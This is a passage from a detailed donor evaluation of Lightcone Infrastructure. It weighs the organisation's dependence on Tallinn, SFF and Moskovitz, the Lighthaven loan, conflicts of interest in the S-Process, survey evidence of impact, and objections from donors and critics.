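The first row is probably the most accurate. Lightcone had most likely received the $420,000 in 2024. The last row assumes that Tallinn withheld nothing, which contradicts Habryka's account of the settlement. None of the three rows includes the matching pledge, because that appeal only began in mid-December 2025.

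These figures support Habryka's claim that Lightcone relies mainly on private individuals and gets only part of its funding from SFF. But Tallinn is a private individual too, and SFF is a process for deciding where his money goes. He was probably the largest donor that year, since even $330,500 is more than twice the $150,000 from Drethelin. If he had stopped giving in 2025, Lightcone could perhaps have borrowed the difference against the building next to Lighthaven. Losing him in 2023 would have been far worse, because SFF recommended $2,143,000 for Lightcone that year, about as much as the four donors Habryka thanks by name gave together.

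Lightcone depended on Tallinn in a different way for the settlement, because it needed a large sum at once. The $1.7 million from Tallinn and SFC was more than eight times what Lightcone had in the bank in November 2024. It's hard to see who else would have paid. Now that the case is over, the main effect of this tie is that Tallinn gives less cash each year.

The Lighthaven loan may matter more than either of these. Lightcone could go bankrupt if it failed to pay the $1 million in yearly interest, and in late 2024 it needed the lender to wait for a payment. A less patient lender could have forced a sale.

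The LessWrong question *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* points to Alameda County records that connect a company of that name with Lightcone's purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven. The records include an "Assignment of Rents", which pledges a property's rental income to a lender as security, so the person asking inferred that Slimrock had lent the money. Slimrock appeared to be a Singapore holding company, and its name was also on the FTX bankruptcy's list of creditors.

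In a follow-up to *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, the person who had asked the question accepted an explanation and described the lender as "an EA rather than a commercial bank", meaning someone in the effective altruism movement. That description would fit Tallinn and many other wealthy people, and neither the question nor the follow-up names an owner. The loan therefore strongly ties Lightcone to Slimrock's owner, but it is not established that the owner is Tallinn.

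A prospective donor should ask Lightcone who the lender is. If it were Tallinn, Lightcone would be paying him about three times the $330,500 in the table's first row in interest, which is more than he would be giving Lightcone. He would also have a lender's power over the campus on top of his influence over the budget as a donor. If the lender is someone else, Lightcone depends on two people whose goodwill it can't easily replace.

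### Building software for its own funder

Lightcone helped build the S-Process, through which it seeks grants, so it could in principle have tilted the rules in its own favour. For example, the S-Process favours applicants with a few strong supporters, and Lightcone has unusually strong ones.

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that building infrastructure to fund oneself was "ripe with potential concerns about corruption and bad incentives". He therefore didn't feel comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Lightcone ran from start to finish.

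SFF is safer because outside recommenders and Tallinn make the decisions, and because the recusal rules cost Lightcone money, even if Lightcone designed them to help itself.

Personal ties seem a more realistic worry than rigged software. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine people, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Habryka lists both among the people who have given to Lightcone or strongly recommended doing so. SFF's rules should have kept them from judging Lightcone, but they could still take part in a process where many of the other participants know Lightcone well.

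Those protections also didn't cover the largest grant, the $1.72 million that probably paid for the settlement, which was more than the plain grants from the 2024 and 2025 rounds combined. It came through the Initiative Committee, outside the S-Process, so Lightcone's software can't have influenced the decision, but the S-Process's recommenders and recusals didn't constrain it either.

The conflict is a good reason to discount Habryka's praise of the system. His best guess is that Lightcone's work roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness of more than $100 million in grants, and he is more confident that the improvement was at least 20% to 30%. He gives no calculation, only a joke in a footnote that the margin is too narrow for the proof.

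The issue could grow. In December 2025 Habryka wanted to help direct an expected surge in donations from employees of AI companies. He thought Anthropic's employees alone might be trying to give away over $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. Lightcone had already taken in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. If Lightcone advises these donors and also asks them for money, it will need its own protections like those SFF provides.

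### The case for giving

Habryka argues that most of Lightcone's large funders left for reasons that had little to do with its cost-effectiveness. Donors usually have reason to suspect a problem when a charity loses most of its large funders. But if Habryka is right, these departures are weak evidence of how much good a donation does, and they leave a good opportunity for donors without the same constraints.

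The best outside support comes from Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone. In a comment that Lightcone reprinted in its 2025 appeal, he wrote that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety, and that he expected this to continue at least into the medium term. He thought many readers who share Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it among their best donation opportunities. His endorsement is more persuasive than a grateful user's because he said he felt no personal debt to Lightcone and had historically felt less aligned with its "vibes".

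Rose relied partly on two surveys. Open Philanthropy surveyed people it thought were doing some of the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, and asked what had helped them get there. About 200 replied in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. After the first survey, Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be and compared the result with each organisation's costs. LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism with its forum. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme, cost less, at $9.

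The 2023 data that Open Philanthropy shared had no such cost estimates, so Habryka divided the number of times respondents named each project by its spending. He got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this an abuse of numbers and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives. That conclusion seems about right.

The surveys are much weaker evidence about harm. Rose points out that these projects had probably helped the respondents, who otherwise wouldn't have been taking the survey. Someone whom LessWrong put off AI safety would be unlikely to be invited. One donor, who gave $10,000 with his wife, described another harm the surveys would miss: politicians might take AI risk less seriously because they associate it with "nerdy weirdos" instead of esteemed professors. Habryka himself wrote in 2024 that the negative effects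 of Lightcone's wider social circle might be as large as the positive effects of AI safety work.

Rose also questioned how much extra spending by the staff would add, because most of LessWrong's value comes from its users' writing. He guessed that the benefit of additional money diminishes perhaps three to ten times as steeply as at many other grantees, though he called this "a very made-up number". He was also sceptical of some projects on Habryka's wish list. But he noted that staff were taking large pay cuts and that thoughtful design can improve online discussion.

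So the timing of a donation matters. If Lightcone has $1.3 million and will close without $1.4 million, the next $100,000 could save everything that Rose values. If it already has $2 million, the same gift pays for a new project or adds to the reserve. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gave $3,000 in the 2024 fundraiser, similarly thought that donations beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid serious cuts were probably worse than some other opportunities.

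Habryka's newer estimates need the same caution. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI for which Lightcone built the website, had 745,423 hours of reader engagement in 2025, compared with 578,733 for 80,000 Hours in its latest impact report. He reasoned that if 80,000 Hours is worth its budget of about $15 million, *AI 2027* could be worth that much too. He gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit, or $4.5 million, which is more than twice its ordinary budget gap. But the AI Futures Project, whose team wrote the scenario, puts Lightcone's share closer to 15%, which would halve the figure to $2.25 million. The comparison also holds only if an hour with the scenario does as much good as an hour of careers advice.

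### Objections to giving, and Lightcone's replies

Mikhail Samin, who recommends against donating, makes the most serious accusations. He says that Lightcone can use its resources in ways the community wouldn't endorse, and that he knows people who regret their donations. He also accuses Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals. Lightcone Infrastructure printed his summary in its own appeal but didn't answer it point by point there. The summary doesn't name the donors or describe the conflicts, so outsiders have a reason to ask questions but little evidence for judging the accusations. Samin's complaint about the cost of LessWrong is easier to assess, and Habryka's reply that a live forum needs developers and moderators answers much of it.

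OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared at an outside group's event at Lighthaven. A commenter thought donors should know if they were supporting a venue that would rent to AI companies. In 2024 Habryka had said he would rent to such teams for a fair price, "and maybe somewhat more as a tax". In 2025 he said the premium for a harmful event could be enormous.

Habryka replied that his policy hadn't changed. He would probably give Google DeepMind's alignment team a substantial discount, charge Anthropic's alignment team a small premium, and charge an OpenAI capabilities team much more. He also refuses to bar guests merely because he disagrees with them, since he wants Lighthaven open to discussion. The two statements are compatible, but a donor who read only the first would have expected a modest surcharge. Publishing the policy would help, because some donors will object to any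 rental that speeds up AI development, whatever the price.

The donor who gave $100,000 and then stopped still thought LessWrong was great and had no complaint about Lightcone's honesty, but felt "meh" about influence campaigns, most conferences and *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the US Democratic Party. Lightcone built the report's website. Lightcone multiplies other people's efforts, and the donor saw few people whose efforts were worth multiplying. The donor would have preferred one or two people to maintain LessWrong while the rest of the team did research or built something new.

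A member of Lightcone's team answered that it already divides its staff among small projects and regularly considers putting LessWrong into maintenance mode, but keeps deciding against it. In his appeal, Habryka defends *Deciding to Win* as an unusual exception. He thinks the quality of American government will matter a great deal for the future, and Lightcone received the market rate and had no role in the content. This answers the worry about subsidising party politics better than the worry about focus. Habryka values the freedom to change direction, so Lightcone's donors are also relying on his choice of the next project.

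Donors with firm views about AI safety may do more good by funding specific work than by funding Lightcone. One evaluator imagined ten kinds of safety work, each producing one unit of good, and supposed that Lightcone makes all of them 20% better. Lightcone would then be worth two units. Good policy work might be worth five, so a donor confident in picking it would do better to fund it directly. Lightcone's small benefit to all ten is more attractive to donors who are less confident in any one approach.

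Several people wanted to fund only part of Lightcone. One would have endorsed Lighthaven without reservation but doubted that LessWrong was better than independent blogs. Another valued LessWrong but suspected that the rest of Lightcone might be harmful.

Habryka replied that earmarking would change nothing, because money is fungible. If he planned to spend $900,000 on LessWrong and donors gave $500,000 for that purpose alone, he could use their money for the site and move $500,000 of general funds elsewhere. Earmarks would matter only if they exceeded what he already planned to spend, which he thinks is unlikely.

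He's right about small earmarks within one organisation. Splitting Lightcone into two organisations with separate budgets would solve the problem, but he wants to remain able to move resources between projects. He says he cares what donors think, so a donor can at least state a preference with the gift.

### Moskovitz and the risk of another dominant donor

Habryka has written that he "pretty intensely" regrets having relied so much on Open Philanthropy. He doesn't want to repeat this with the AI companies, and would rather not get more than about 40–50% of Lightcone's funding from their employees. He exempts Google DeepMind's safety staff, who he thinks are under less social and financial pressure.

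A commenter objected that twenty or more independent-minded employees were unlikely to withdraw their money together. Habryka agreed that relying on these employees would be safer than relying entirely on Open Philanthropy. But he thought that people in the same social group tend to share beliefs, and that Lightcone would feel pressure not to offend these donors even if none of them made a threat.

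The same reasoning applies with more force to a single donor, who doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. Tallinn's share in 2025 was probably well below 40%, but Moskovitz's could be far above it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3,011,000 for Lightcone in 2026 that appears to come from Moskovitz. This is the largest amount in what appears to be his column of the list, followed by $1,723,000 for the Effective Institutions Project. Tallinn's recommendation for Lightcone is at most $335,500 in cash.

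This money was not part of the original plan for the round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund described to applicants, since its call named Tallinn as the funder. Another $376,000 in the 2026 list goes to Lightcone as the receiving charity for GD Research and Missing Measures, so it doesn't help with Lightcone's own budget.

If Moskovitz pays the full $3 million, it will cover Lightcone's ordinary budget gap of about $2 million a year for a year and a half. The case for an emergency donation would then be much weaker, and further gifts would mostly support the kind of expansion that Rose doubted. They would still make Lightcone less vulnerable if Moskovitz didn't renew his support, but a donor who cares mainly about that could wait, or commit to a smaller gift every year. Donors considering a large gift now would benefit from first asking Lightcone whether the money has arrived and how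 long it is meant to last.
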